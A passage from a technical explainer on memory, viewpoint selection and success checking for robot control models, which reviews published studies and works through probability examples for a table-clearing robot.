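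How the memory connects to the rest of the model also affects performance. The same sampled frames gave average scores of 30.7%, 36.3% or 44.5%, depending on where they entered the network.

### Does any design win?

SimpleMemVLA scores highest in all four RoboMME groups among the systems in the table, excluding people and the text with true information. But it uses a different base model from most of the others and trains on written descriptions of each sub-task. To separate the effect of memory from these differences, Yin and colleagues built three other memories on their own base model, using the same training data. Eight retrieved frames gave 31.5%, a compressed history of 64 tokens gave 22.6%, and a learned state gave 20.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full window.

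They argue that the other designs fail because they must select what to keep before it is clear what the robot will need. That is probably part of the explanation, but their versions of those designs were weak. The eight frames were evenly spaced, without timestamps or any information about their order, so the comparison didn't really test well-chosen keyframes. MemER and SimpleARM both scored higher than any of the three.

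The window also does worse than other methods on some tasks. On the RoboMemArena benchmark, SimpleMemVLA had the best average of the trained systems but succeeded in only 35.8% of the "transferring" tasks, compared with 63.8% for sampled frames. On MIKASA-Robo, a small policy trained separately for each task did better than SimpleMemVLA at remembering one of three colours (80% against 71%) but much worse with nine (17% against 59%).

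A window also works only if it is long enough. In one task, the robot had to remember a block that it had covered about 25 seconds earlier. It succeeded with a 30-second window and failed with a 15-second one. The researchers chose a separate window for each benchmark, from 3 seconds at 20 frames a second to 126 seconds at one frame a second. No single window is an obvious choice for a robot that does many jobs in a day.

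On a real two-armed robot, SimpleMemVLA covered coloured blocks and then uncovered them in the right order in 35 of 60 trials, and returned a block to where it started in 28 of 40. Most failures seemed to come from poor grasps. The researchers tested no other kind of memory on that robot, so the evidence that a window of earlier frames works better than other kinds of memory comes from simulation.

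### When the robot copies itself

Giving a robot more history can make it perform worse, partly because the easiest way to predict a demonstrator's next action is often to repeat the previous one.

Suppose that in a demonstration the arm waits 3 seconds for a guest to put down a cup and then moves for 3 seconds. At ten steps a second, the demonstration has 60 steps, and the rule "do the same as in the previous step" correctly predicts 58 of the 59 steps after the first. A network that learns this rule makes few errors in training without using any information about the cup. On the real robot, it never starts moving, because its previous action was always to wait.

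Mark and colleagues recount that De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this kind of error causal confusion in 2019, and that Wen and colleagues called it the copycat problem in 2020. Leaving past actions out of the input isn't enough to prevent it, because a series of images also shows how the arm has been moving. In the marshmallow task, the robot given evenly spaced frames sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

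One remedy is training the network to predict longer chunks of actions, which it can't do just by repeating the last action. Mark and colleagues trained networks to predict 10 or 50 actions at a time, then tested how accurately the number of buttons the robot had pressed could be estimated from their internal features. The error on the robot's own runs was 7.2 times as high as on new demonstrations for the 10-action networks, and 2.9 times as high for the 50-action networks. The robot can still react quickly because it doesn't have to run the whole chunk. A network trained on 50 actions did better than one trained on 10 even when the robot ran only the first 10 actions of each chunk.

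*μVLA* instead prevents its memory tokens from reading the actions the model predicts, so the memory can draw only on the images, the instruction, the arm's position and its own earlier contents. The evidence for this remedy is weaker. Only one pair of versions differed in this restriction alone, and average success was 57% for both.

A memory made of past actions probably works because the 128 codes can represent the stage of a task but not the exact last movement. Passing on the full state instead of a code reduced success in the three-goal task from 94% to 60%.

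### When the history looks unfamiliar

Demonstrators usually grasp a cup on the first attempt. If the robot misses twice, its history contains two failed grasps, a sequence that may not appear in any demonstration. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so no practical dataset covers them all.

Mark and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be in a simulated task where the robot had to enter a seven-digit password. Extra training in counting the buttons pressed so far made the network count better on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs, counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and task success fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. An auditor who tested the memory only on recorded demonstrations would therefore have approved the worse version.

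Keyframes help because they leave out incidental differences between runs. If the software saves a frame only when a grasp succeeds, a run with two misses has the same keyframes as a run with none. More demonstrations can also help. In the mug task, performance with evenly spaced frames got worse at first as demonstrations were added, but eventually matched performance with keyframes.

Text memory has the same weakness. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier system, MEM, in which a running list of sub-tasks worked less well than a summary because repeated attempts made the list unlike any in training. A planner should therefore record "cup 3 still on table" rather than list every failed grasp.

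All this makes SimpleMemVLA's success with a full minute of frames surprising. Its base model had already learned from timestamped video, unlike Mark and colleagues' policies, and the sentence about the current sub-task may filter out incidental details. Neither team tested the other's design on its own robot, so this explanation is a guess. Until tests show otherwise, builders should expect a long window to harm a policy that has never trained on video.

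### When the record is wrong

A misread image normally affects one decision, but a mistake stored in memory can affect every later decision. In the marshmallow task, Gemini sometimes counted an empty-handed drop as a successful one, so the robot pressed the button too early. Missed or late events can also hurt performance. In the mug task, the robot succeeded in 60% of trials with keyframes from Gemini and 70% with perfect ones. Each query took 3 to 5 seconds, so a keyframe sometimes arrived after the decision that needed it.

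Suppose the table-clearing robot's software has a 1% chance of recording a false event from each image. Over 300 images, the chance of at least one false entry is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

If the software records an event only when two frames in a row show it, and errors are independent, the chance of recording a false event falls to about 3%. In practice it will fall less, because the model tends to make the same mistake on two frames taken from the same spot. The rule also makes the robot miss any event that appears in only one frame, such as a 0.8-second reach.

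Osterberg and colleagues reduce false entries by also training their classifier on frames in which nothing happens, so that "no event" is its default answer. Zhang and colleagues have SimpleARM check the evidence before it changes an entry. A builder can also store the image and time behind each entry so that software or a person can correct the entry later.

An auditor can test how much the robot relies on a memory by editing it and replaying the decision. Yin and colleagues hid the frames of one completed pick-and-place from SimpleMemVLA, and its count fell by exactly one. When they inserted frames from another run that showed a block under a different cover, the robot chose that cover. Hiding irrelevant frames changed nothing. The robot was therefore using the relevant frames to decide, but it would use false ones just as readily.

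### What memory can't supply

A memory of earlier frames can't include events that those frames didn't capture, such as the brief reaches that the table-clearing robot misses between frames. Memory also doesn't help with a cup that has been behind the box since before the robot arrived. The robot has to plan to gather that information by going to look behind the box.

A correct memory can also go stale when somebody else moves things. With the earlier starting belief of 0.96 and a 10% chance per gap that somebody takes the cup, the belief after n gaps without a view of it should be

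b = 0.96 × 0.9ⁿ

If an object has a 10% chance of being moved in each two-second gap between frames, the chance that its remembered position is still correct falls below 0.5 after seven gaps, or 14 seconds. If the chance of movement is only 1% per gap, the same fall takes a little over two minutes. A builder can measure how often people move things at the site and give each kind of memory entry its own expiry time. "I have cleared three cups" can stay for the whole job, but "the cup is behind the box" may need checking within seconds.

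SimpleARM partly protects against stale positions because it stores which object matters but locates it again in the current image before the robot acts. If it can't find the object, the memory doesn't change the planned step. This protection works only for objects in view. None of the results above measures what happens when somebody moves a hidden object without the robot seeing it, which is common on a shared table. An auditor can test this by showing the robot a cup, blocking its view, removing the cup and counting how often the robot still reaches for it.

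### Choosing a memory for the task

Most of these results come from VLAs and smaller policies. A learned state requires training the model, so a builder who uses a planner such as GPT-6 Astra through its provider can give it memory only as frames, keyframes or text.

| What the robot has to remember | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How many times it has done something | Text record with a counter | One false entry spoils the count |
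| An exact place or what something looked like | Keyframes | The detector misses the event or reports it late |
| Both progress and places | Keyframes with text | Errors in either one |
| The order or timing of events in the last minute or so | Window of frames with timestamps, in a model trained on video | The evidence is older than the window |
| Its own progress in a few tasks it has trained on, with little computing power | Learned state | Long delays, new kinds of task, a changed update rate |
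| Nothing beyond the current image | No memory | An added memory may introduce new errors |

The table-clearing robot has to keep track of which places it has checked and where it last saw each cup. A reasonable first version would send the planner the last five images, one keyframe for each cup that has gone out of sight, and a short text log with timestamped entries. With six keyframes and 20 entries, this takes about 3,050 tokens instead of 75,000. The builder should test it against two simpler versions, one with no memory and one that keeps only the first image of the table, using runs in which the robot makes mistakes and people move the cups.

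## Getting a better view before acting

To find a cup that has been behind the box all along, the robot has to see the table from somewhere else. A builder can add a camera, let the robot move its camera or the obstacle, or train the model to generate an image of the missing view.

| Option | Cost in advance | Cost at each decision | Can it show something no camera has seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a camera | Buying, mounting and calibrating it, and usually retraining a VLA | One more image to process | Yes |
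| Move the camera | A movable mount and a way to track its position | Often several seconds | Yes |
| Move the obstacle | A skill for moving it safely | Often several seconds, and some risk of a spill | Yes |
| Generate the view | Training images from both viewpoints | Computing time | No |

Li and colleagues, who built LIBERO-Occ, chose to generate the extra view because additional cameras need calibration, maintenance and a suitable place, and movable ones need extra hardware. The additional image itself adds little to a planner's input. For the table-clearing robot, a second camera would add about 250 tokens to the roughly 3,050 tokens of history its planner already receives.

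### Where the second view should come from

A new camera helps only if it can see past the obstacle. To see the base of a cup at distance D over a box of height b at distance d, a camera has to be at least this far above the table:

H = b × D ÷ (D − d)

The table-clearing robot's camera is 15 cm above the tabletop. If an 8 cm tall box is 100 cm from the camera and a cup is 30 cm behind the box, the camera must be about 35 cm above the table (8 × 130 ÷ 30) to see the whole cup, which is 20 cm higher than it is now. If the cup were only 10 cm behind the box, the camera would have to be 88 cm above the table.

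The robot can also look around the side of the box. If the box is 20 cm wide and a 6 cm wide cup stands 30 cm behind its centre, the camera begins to see the cup after moving 33 cm sideways and sees all of it after 53 cm.

In the earlier tests with hidden objects, robots did much better with a wrist camera or a camera that a second arm could move.

*SaPaVe* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds camera movement into the VLA, so the same model decides where to look and how to grasp. In one example, an obstacle hides a white bowl from both the robot's forward view and an outside camera, so the robot has to turn its own camera to find the bowl. The system averaged 75.2% success on its developers' benchmark, more than any model they compared it with. That average doesn't show how much of the lead comes from moving the camera, but a builder could measure this by comparing the same model with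 its camera free and with it held still.

*ActiveVLA* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses virtual cameras instead. It reconstructs the scene in 3D and renders it from viewpoints that show the target more clearly, so it can replace an awkward angle without moving any hardware. But as with the re-rendered images described earlier, any rendering of a cup hidden from every real camera is a guess.

### When more images help and when they confuse

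Extra views can also make a model's answers worse. In *More Views, More Problems?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2026), a robot arm photographed tools from directly above and from many points on a dome around them. Vision-language models described the tool in each image, and the researchers scored the descriptions against correct ones.

The best of the extra views often beat the view from above. For Qwen 2.5 VL, it improved the scores for up to 70% of the real tools. For example, the model described a pair of tweezers as "metal tongs" from above and as "metal tweezers" from the best view. These results show how much a well-chosen view could help, but the researchers found the best view by comparing every description with the correct answer, which a working robot can't do.

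The average score across the extra views was often lower than the score for the view from above. A robot that picked one of the extra views at random could expect this average, so moving the camera without a good reason can make recognition worse.

Tavella and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 merge the descriptions from all the views into one. The merged description usually beat the average single-view description but not the best one. Merging turned "red and yellow pliers" into the more precise "insulated combination pliers". With 3D-printed copies of the tools, which lacked the original colours and textures, the merged description was often worse than the one from the overhead view. GPT-4.1 described a wing nut as a "Black three-blade boat propeller".

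Merging views helps when different views lead to different mistakes. Suppose a model misidentifies cups in 30% of views. If the mistakes are independent, a majority vote over five views is wrong only 16% of the time. If the mistakes all come from unusual-looking cups that the model misreads from every side, the vote is still wrong 30% of the time. A step that merges written descriptions also can't check them against the images.

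These tests measured descriptions, not robot actions, but similar cases occur in robot control. While assembling LEGO for Dai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 accidentally lifted two bricks by about 30 mm, checked another viewpoint, then lowered the bricks and freed its gripper. Yet even with several views, models still overlooked bricks that were misaligned by a few millimetres, so a new view helps only if the model can detect the difference it shows.

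A builder should therefore start with the robot's usual view and one that shows the hidden area, and add more views only if they improve the robot's decisions in a replay.

### Planning a look as an action

A robot with a movable camera has to decide when to use it. Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, treat looking as an action that a planner can schedule like any other:

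1. A language model translates the instruction into a logical goal, such as "every empty cup is in the bin".
2. A vision-language model labels each relevant fact as true, false or unknown. If the robot can see only the side of a cup, "the cup is empty" is unknown.
3. A classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, schedules a look if the plan depends on an unknown fact.
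4. The planner can't know what the look will reveal, so it assumes the result that makes the task easiest.
5. The robot carries out the plan. If the look gives a different result or reveals a new object, the planner makes a new plan from what the robot now knows.

Suppose a robot has to clear a closed drawer. It first plans to open the drawer and look inside, on the assumption that it is empty. The robot opens the drawer and sees a block, so its new plan includes steps for moving the block to a bin.

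Assuming the easiest result keeps the search short. A plan covering every combination of ten unknown facts might need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. This planner follows one branch and makes a new plan only when the assumption turns out to be wrong.

Checking something can take a robot several actions. To find out whether a cup with a lid is empty, it might have to remove the lid, put it down and hold its camera above the cup. The robot can also check without a camera. In one of the tests, it had to find the empty boxes among several sealed ones by weighing them on a scale.

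The researchers tested the method in a simulation made from real photographs. When the system chose an action, it received photos of the resulting scene. All the methods used GPT-4o, an older model. The table shows success over ten runs.

| Method | Move cups in plain view | Clear a closed drawer | Find empty boxes by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o chooses actions from images | 30% | 0% | 0% |
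| GPT-4o describes the images, then plans from the text | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o labels facts, then plans without tracking uncertainty | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Three labels and planned looks | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The differences on the last two tasks are too large to be chance, although a method that failed all ten runs could still plausibly have a true success rate of up to 26%. The successful method kept track of unknown facts, but it also used a classical planner where the others used GPT-4o. Without a test of the classical planner with only true and false labels, it isn't clear how much the "unknown" label contributed. A current model such as GPT-6 Astra might do better than GPT-4o without a separate planner, since it found the hidden corkscrew by moving its wrist camera.

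The first task tested whether the robot would inspect cups unnecessarily, since all of them were already in plain view. Zhao and colleagues scored each successful run by dividing the fewest possible steps by the number taken. Their method averaged 1.00, so it never wasted a step. The method that planned from descriptions also succeeded every time but averaged 0.49, taking roughly twice as many steps as necessary. In the drawer task, even the successful runs of Zhao and colleagues' method took about two and a half times as many steps as necessary.

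The system also ran on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Three cups stood on two tables, and the robot couldn't tell from the front whether the cups were empty. It walked closer, looked into them from above and put an empty one in a bin. This was a demonstration, with no success rate reported and no comparison with another method.

Zhao and colleagues assume that every observation is correct and that only the robot changes anything. Once a fact becomes true or false, it never goes back to unknown by itself. This can cause mistakes on a shared table. If GPT-4o labels a half-full cup as empty, nothing prompts the planner to check again. If a guest refills a cup after the robot has checked it, the label stays "empty" until a new image corrects it. A builder can reset such labels to "unknown" after an expiry time, as with other memory entries.

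The method also can't search places it has no description of. The planner can schedule a look behind the box only if someone has defined "the space behind the box is empty" as a fact the robot can check.

### Using probabilities instead of three labels

The label "unknown" doesn't distinguish a cup that is almost certainly behind the box from one that almost certainly isn't. *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes software that keeps a probability for each fact. The software asks GPT-4.1 whether a fact is true, false or "null", meaning that the image doesn't show enough to tell, and reads the probability the model gives each answer.

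If "null" is the most likely answer, the belief stays as it was. Otherwise the software takes p, the probability of "true" relative to "false", and updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × p ÷ (1 − p)

For a belief of 0.6, the odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If the model gives p = 0.8, the new odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6, and the belief rises to 0.86.

The "null" answer matters because vision-language models have learned mostly from questions whose answers are visible in the image. When asked about something hidden, they may give a probability that means little. Suppose the model gives p = 0.4 for a cup behind the box in each of ten frames from the same spot. The formula would lower the belief from 0.6 to 0.03, although the robot has learned nothing about the cup. With "null", the belief would stay at 0.6.

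The planner then takes the most likely states of the world until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 0.9, and looks for one plan that works in all of them. In one example, the robot has to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl is inside a closed cabinet. A method that plans directly from the image sends the robot straight to the bowl and fails. This planner has the robot open the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

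A robot that has such a plan doesn't need to settle the question before it starts. The table-clearing robot could push the box aside before reaching, whether or not there is a cup behind it. This makes sense if moving the box is quick and safe.

Azran and colleagues illustrate their method with simulated household examples and don't measure how often it succeeds. They leave estimating the value of a look to future work.

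### When a look is worth the time

Suppose the table-clearing robot is about to reach behind the box. There is a 30% chance that no cup is there, in which case the reach wastes 40 seconds. If the robot reaches without looking, it loses 0.3 × 40 = 12 seconds on average. A look that always reveals whether a cup is there prevents that loss and takes 5 seconds, so the robot should look first, which saves 7 seconds on average.

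In general, a perfect look is worth taking if

chance of a wrong action × cost of the wrong action > cost of the look

With these timings, the robot should look first whenever the chance of a wasted reach is above 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5%. If a wrong reach could also break something, the threshold is lower. A 1% chance of an accident that takes 20 minutes to clean up adds 12 seconds to the average time a reach takes.

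Real looks are less reliable. In the first example of a belief update, the model reported a cup 80% of the time when there was one and 5% of the time when there wasn't. Suppose the robot reaches only if the model reports a cup, and missing a cup adds 20 seconds because the robot has to come back for it.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The look itself | 5 | 5.0 s |
| Reaching for a cup that isn't there | 0.3 × 0.05 × 40 | 0.6 s |
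| Overlooking a cup that is there | 0.7 × 0.2 × 20 | 2.8 s |
| Total with a look | | 8.4 s |
| Total without a look | 0.3 × 40 | 12.0 s |

Looking first still saves 3.6 seconds. If coming back for an overlooked cup took more than about 46 seconds, the robot would do better to reach straight away. Looking also doesn't help if the robot would do the same thing whatever it saw.

The time needed for a look includes the model's response time. The table-clearing robot's planner takes 1.5 seconds, which leaves 3.5 seconds for driving and taking the picture. Du and colleagues measured 31.9 seconds per decision for GPT-6 Astra. At that speed, a look that needed an extra decision would take far longer than the 12 seconds it could save. A builder with a slow planner can instead have a small detector check the new image, or choose a route that brings the hidden area into view along the way.

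The 30% should come from the robot's records, because a language model's stated probability may be badly calibrated. If the robot has logged 200 reaches behind a box and found nothing in 60 of them, 30% is a reasonable estimate for similar tables.

### Knowing when to stop looking

The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop looking. After the model reports a cup, the chance that none is there falls from 30% to 2.6%. Reaching at that point wastes about 1 second on average, so another 5-second look would take more time than it could save.

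If the model detects no cup, there is still a 33% chance that it missed one. Moving on therefore loses 0.33 × 20 = 6.6 seconds on average. A second look of the same quality would raise the total to about 7.7 seconds, so the robot should move on. Even that figure assumes the second look comes from a different position, since the model would probably make the same mistake again from the same place.

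Current language models don't seem to take more views when an object is harder to see, though they should need more. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, the model moves a simulated camera around a partly hidden object until it decides to name the object. They found no significant correlation between how much was hidden and how many steps the models took. They conclude that the models stop too early on hard cases and fail, and inspect easy ones for too long.

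The test used only 20 scenes made from eight objects. With 20 scenes, a single model's correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a weak tendency to look more at hidden objects.

In another test, the models controlled a camera well enough to photograph an identity document despite glare, shadows and obstructions in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and the software around it. Each picture had to pass seven quality checks. The faults in a bad photograph of a document are visible in the picture, but a model identifying a hidden object has to judge whether it has seen enough views, which may be harder than controlling the camera.

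A builder can therefore put the rule for when to stop looking in the software around the model. For example, the software could require a second view whenever a box blocks a place the robot is about to declare clear, and allow at most three looks at each place. An auditor can check an existing robot by comparing the number of looks with how much was hidden, separately for right and wrong decisions. If the wrong decisions cluster in cases where much was hidden and the robot looked only once, it is stopping too early.

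### Generating the missing view

If a robot has only one fixed camera, its model can still try to work out what a second one would show. Li and colleagues call this viewpoint imagination. They start from the same video-trained model as UniVLA, the best existing VLA in their occluded scenes, and train it in two stages:

1. The model receives the blocked image from the fixed camera and the instruction, and learns to generate the image that the wrist camera took at the same moment.
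2. It learns to generate the wrist image and then the robot's actions, using both the real and the generated image. Training penalises errors in both, with the image errors given half weight.

When the robot runs, the model receives one real image, generates the wrist view and predicts ten actions. If the robot has a wrist camera, its image can replace the generated one. The table shows success in LIBERO-Occ's scenes.

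| Suite | UniVLA, one camera | Generated wrist view | Same model, real wrist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.00% | 76.40% | 83.00% |
| Goal | 67.40% | 74.60% | 81.00% |
| Object | 78.80% | 84.20% | 92.00% |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 21.20% | 25.00% | 40.00% |
| Average | 57.10% | 65.05% | 74.00% |

On average, the generated view closed almost half the gap between UniVLA's success rate and the rate with a real wrist image. It helped much less on the longer tasks, where the real view added another 15 points. All these results come from simulation.

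The 74.00% is also lower than what a real camera can achieve. One existing VLA gained 45.5 points from a real wrist view. The weakest existing VLA started at 40.55%, so the one that gained 45.5 points must have reached at least 86%, assuming both sets of results come from the same trials. Builders with room for a wrist camera should install one.

Two other tests suggest that the generated image itself contributed to the improvement. When the researchers gave it to UniVLA, success rose from 55.25% to 62.00%, though with only 400 runs per version, the difference is borderline statistically significant. When they left out the first training stage, their own model succeeded only 36.25% of the time, well below UniVLA without a generated view, so poorly learned images can apparently be worse than no second view.

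Another version had no penalty for image errors in the second stage. The model then mixed text into its images and failed every task, because its actions depended on the image it had just generated. Software on a real robot should check that the model has produced a valid image before carrying out the actions.

### Why an expected view isn't evidence

A generated view adds no information about the current scene beyond what is in the real image. Suppose two tables each have a box on them, a cup is completely hidden behind one of the boxes, and the camera's images of the two tables are identical. A real wrist camera could distinguish the tables. A generated view comes from the same input in both cases, so it could be right about both only by luck. If the robot put the probability of a hidden cup at 0.6 before generating the view, it should still put it at 0.6 afterwards.

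The method can still improve decisions because most images contain more information than a VLA uses. If the rim of a bowl shows above a box, the model can estimate where the rest is from the rim and what it has learned about bowls. LIBERO-Occ suits this method because its developers removed scenes in which the target was almost invisible. Even so, when the occluder hid parts of both the object and its destination, the model succeeded in only 35.43% of scenes, compared with 28.00% for UniVLA. Li and colleagues warn that the generated view may be wrong when the real image shows very little, especially when both the object and its destination are partly hidden.

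A model's guess at a hidden view can be mistaken for a camera image. If most boxes in the training images had a cup behind them, the model may generate a cup behind every box. The robot may then reach for a cup that isn't there, and anyone reading the log will see a clear picture of it. The log should therefore mark which images are generated.

The method still needs a second camera to collect training data, which must include images from both viewpoints taken at the same moment. A builder with recordings from only one camera has to make new ones first.

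Li and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate their own uncertainty. A builder could try a simple form of this by generating the view several times with some randomness. If the cup appears in a different place each time, or only in some of the images, the robot should take a real look. Matching images are weaker evidence, since the model may make the same wrong guess every time. To measure how often that happens, the builder can photograph the same tables with and without a completely hidden cup and count how often the generated view shows a cup.

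## Confirming before and after an action

A robot can fail even with a clear view. The table-clearing robot may close its gripper beside a cup, or lift the cup and drop it on the way to the tray. If nothing checks the result, the planner's log will still list the cup as cleared. Builders therefore add confirmation steps, and many also monitor the action while it runs.

### What to check, and who checks it

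| When | Question | Checker that uses cameras | Checker that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Is the cup still there, and is the way to it clear? | The planner, with a fresh image | A distance sensor on the gripper |
| During | Is the arm making normal progress? | A monitor that reads the VLA's internal signals | A force sensor in the wrist |
| After | Is the cup in the tray? | A second model, with images from two cameras | A scale under the tray |

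The planner can check its own work with one more call, but it may repeat its mistake. If it mistook a jar for a cup, it will probably confirm that the robot has picked up the cup. A second model may make different mistakes, but it is still limited to what its images show. If a gripper tries to close fully and stops at 6 cm, it is holding something, whatever the camera shows. However, that width isn't enough to tell a cup from a jar. A person can answer almost any of these questions, but doing so takes time and attention.

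A check made before an action soon goes out of date. If, as before, there is a 10% chance every 2 seconds that somebody takes the cup, there is an 8% chance that it is gone by the time the planner answers 1.5 seconds later. The chance is 0.5% for a small detector that answers in 0.1 seconds, and about 80% at the 31.9 seconds that Du and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra.

### What one pass is worth

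Suppose the robot's actions succeed 70% of the time, and a checker looks at the result of each one. It passes 90% of the successes and, by mistake, 20% of the failures. Out of 100 actions:

| Checker's verdict | Actions that succeeded | Actions that failed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 63 | 6 | 91% |
| Fail | 7 | 24 | 23% |

One pass therefore raises the robot's confidence from 70% to 91%. If a second check errs independently of the first, it passes 56.7 of the 63 successes and 1.2 of the 6 failures, so a second pass raises confidence to 98%.

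Requiring two passes makes the robot reject 19% of its successes instead of 10%. If it repeats the action after every rejection, it will sometimes reach for a cup that is already in the tray. Of the actions that get a "fail" verdict, 23% have succeeded, so the robot should look again before it retries.

A check before the action raises the 70% success rate itself. Suppose 12 of the 30 failures happen because no cup is there, and a check beforehand prevents 80% of those but also stops 10% of all other attempts. About 82 of the 100 actions then go ahead, and 63 of them succeed, which is 77%. If a single check afterwards passes, confidence that the action succeeded is now 94% instead of 91%.

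### Asking again about the same image

The 98% figure holds only if the two checks are independent. If the same model gives the same answer every time it is given the same image, a second check adds no information and confidence stays at 91%.

Real checkers fall between these extremes. Suppose the gripper hides the cup in 10% of successes and 15% of failures, and the checker always passes those images. Its other errors occur at random on each call. Overall, it still passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures, but a second pass on the same image raises confidence only from 91% to 92.5%. Five passes in a row lower it to 90%, because a visible success may be rejected at random on any call, while a hidden failure passes every time.

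Checking the same images again can help when the images are good and the first check was poor. *RoboGaze* (2026) describes software that looks for faults in computer-generated videos of robots, such as a hand passing through a cup. Vision-language models told to search for faults usually reported some even in clips that had none, and correctly cleared only 17% of these clean clips on average. RoboGaze adds a critic that re-examines each reported fault and rejects it if normal events explain the images better, for example if an object that supposedly vanished is only hidden behind something. Average accuracy on clean clips rose to 85%.

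The critic receives the same video segment as the model that reported the fault, so it can correct errors of judgement but can't fill gaps in what the camera recorded. Filling those gaps requires a second check with another camera or another sensor. A scale under the tray, for example, isn't affected when the gripper blocks the camera, though it can be wrong for other reasons, such as a guest leaning on the tray.

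### Detectors that judge success from images

Grislain and colleagues trained a vision-language model to detect whether a robot had done what it was instructed to do. Their detector, I-FailSense, receives a few frames from a finished action, joined into one picture. Three small networks process the model's internal signals at different depths, and each votes on the result. The model's own answer counts as two votes, so a "success" verdict requires votes for success from either the model and at least one network, or all three networks.

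Overall accuracy was 91% in simulation with one camera view and 74% on real footage with two. A builder also needs to know how many of the errors were made on successful actions and how many on failed ones. The table shows the pass rates derived from the published results, and what each verdict would mean for an action that succeeds 70% of the time.

| Checker and footage | Successes passed | Failures passed | Chance of success after "pass" | Chance of success after "fail" |
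|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense, simulation, one view | 94% | 13% | 94% | 13% |
| I-FailSense, simulation, two views | 92% | 16% | 93% | 17% |
| I-FailSense, real, one view | 63% | 21% | 88% | 52% |
| I-FailSense, real, two views | 70% | 21% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, real, two views | 60% | 9% | 94% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, real, two views | 21% | 5% | 91% | 66% |

On real footage, a "pass" from any of these checkers is fairly informative, but after a "fail" the action is about as likely to have succeeded as failed. After a "fail" from GPT-4o, the action probably succeeded, because GPT-4o rejected almost four out of five successes. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are older models that had no training for this task. I-FailSense did well on real footage only after its small networks had trained on real recordings. When they had trained only in simulation, it passed just 32% of the real successes with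 two views.

Adding the second view, from the gripper's camera, raised accuracy on real footage from 71% to 74% for I-FailSense and from 69% to 75% for Qwen2.5-VL. In simulation, it lowered I-FailSense's accuracy from 91% to 88%. Grislain and colleagues suggest that real footage has more distracting objects and less stable camera positions, so the extra view helps more there. The differences for I-FailSense come from only a few recordings and could be due to chance.

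To create the failures in these tests, the researchers paired recordings of successful actions with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a video of a robot lifting the red one. The tests therefore measure whether a checker can detect that the robot cleared the wrong cup, but not whether it can detect that the robot dropped one. In a separate test of 400 simulated failures, most of which were errors such as missed grasps, I-FailSense detected 89%. That test included no successful actions, so it can't measure how often I-FailSense raises false alarms.

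Newer robot-reasoning models offer success detection as a standard feature. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which is better at understanding several camera views at once. The company reports that the model recognises successful actions better than its predecessor and Gemini 3.0 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain for planning*. Its successor judges success from raw video instead of snapshots, which Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says helps it catch failures mid-action. ENTER.CO's *Google presenta Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the model estimates how much of a task is left and can tell when to stop filling a coffee cup. These are the developer's claims about its own products, so a builder still has to measure both pass rates on the robot's own footage.

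Neither Grislain and colleagues nor the studies of internal monitors below report how accuracy changes when the view is blocked or the checker gets fewer frames. A builder can measure this with 100 recorded actions whose results are known. The checker judges each action from the normal frames, from half as many, and from the normal frames with the target painted over. If hiding the cup raises the share of failures the checker passes from 20% to 60%, and it still passes 90% of successes, a pass from the blocked view raises confidence that the action succeeded only from 70% to 78%.

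### Monitors that run during an action

A check at the end of an action comes too late to stop a spill. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a VLA's internal signals while the robot moves. The researchers noticed that these signals drift into the same region when a VLA is failing, even on different tasks. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the signals into a failure score. The network takes less than a millisecond per decision.

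On simulated tasks that the monitor had not trained on, a failed run got a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the VLAs assigned to their own next movements were much less useful for detecting failure, at 55% to 62%.

Even the 78% may be too high. In the *LIBERO*-based tests in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly. A simple progress monitor's result fell from 98% to 64% when it was scored on only the early part of each run. SAFE's evaluation also used LIBERO and took the highest score from the whole run, so part of its result may reflect how long the runs lasted.

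Delay is just as hard to compare between studies. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages the detection time only over failures that the monitor detects. SAFE's evaluation also includes missed failures and counts them as detected at the end of the run. If a monitor catches one failure in ten, a fifth of the way through the run, its average detection time is 20% of the run by the first definition and 92% by the second.

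Many failure alarms come after the failure has begun. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to mark the start of each failure. One version of SAFE raised its alarms late on average in three of four settings. In the worst setting, OpenVLA on new tasks, the delay was 27% of the run, or more than 5 seconds of a 20-second action. The paper's own method raised its alarms slightly before the failure began.

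*VLA-FAIL* (2026) shows why some alarms are late on real robots. One of its two detectors looks for disagreement between overlapping action chunks, which has to persist before the score crosses the threshold. In some failures, the VLA's actions stay consistent and its internal signals look normal, so both detectors react late or not at all. A robot that reaches smoothly for a cup that isn't there could fail in this way, because a monitor that reads the VLA's signals has no separate camera to check whether the cup is there.

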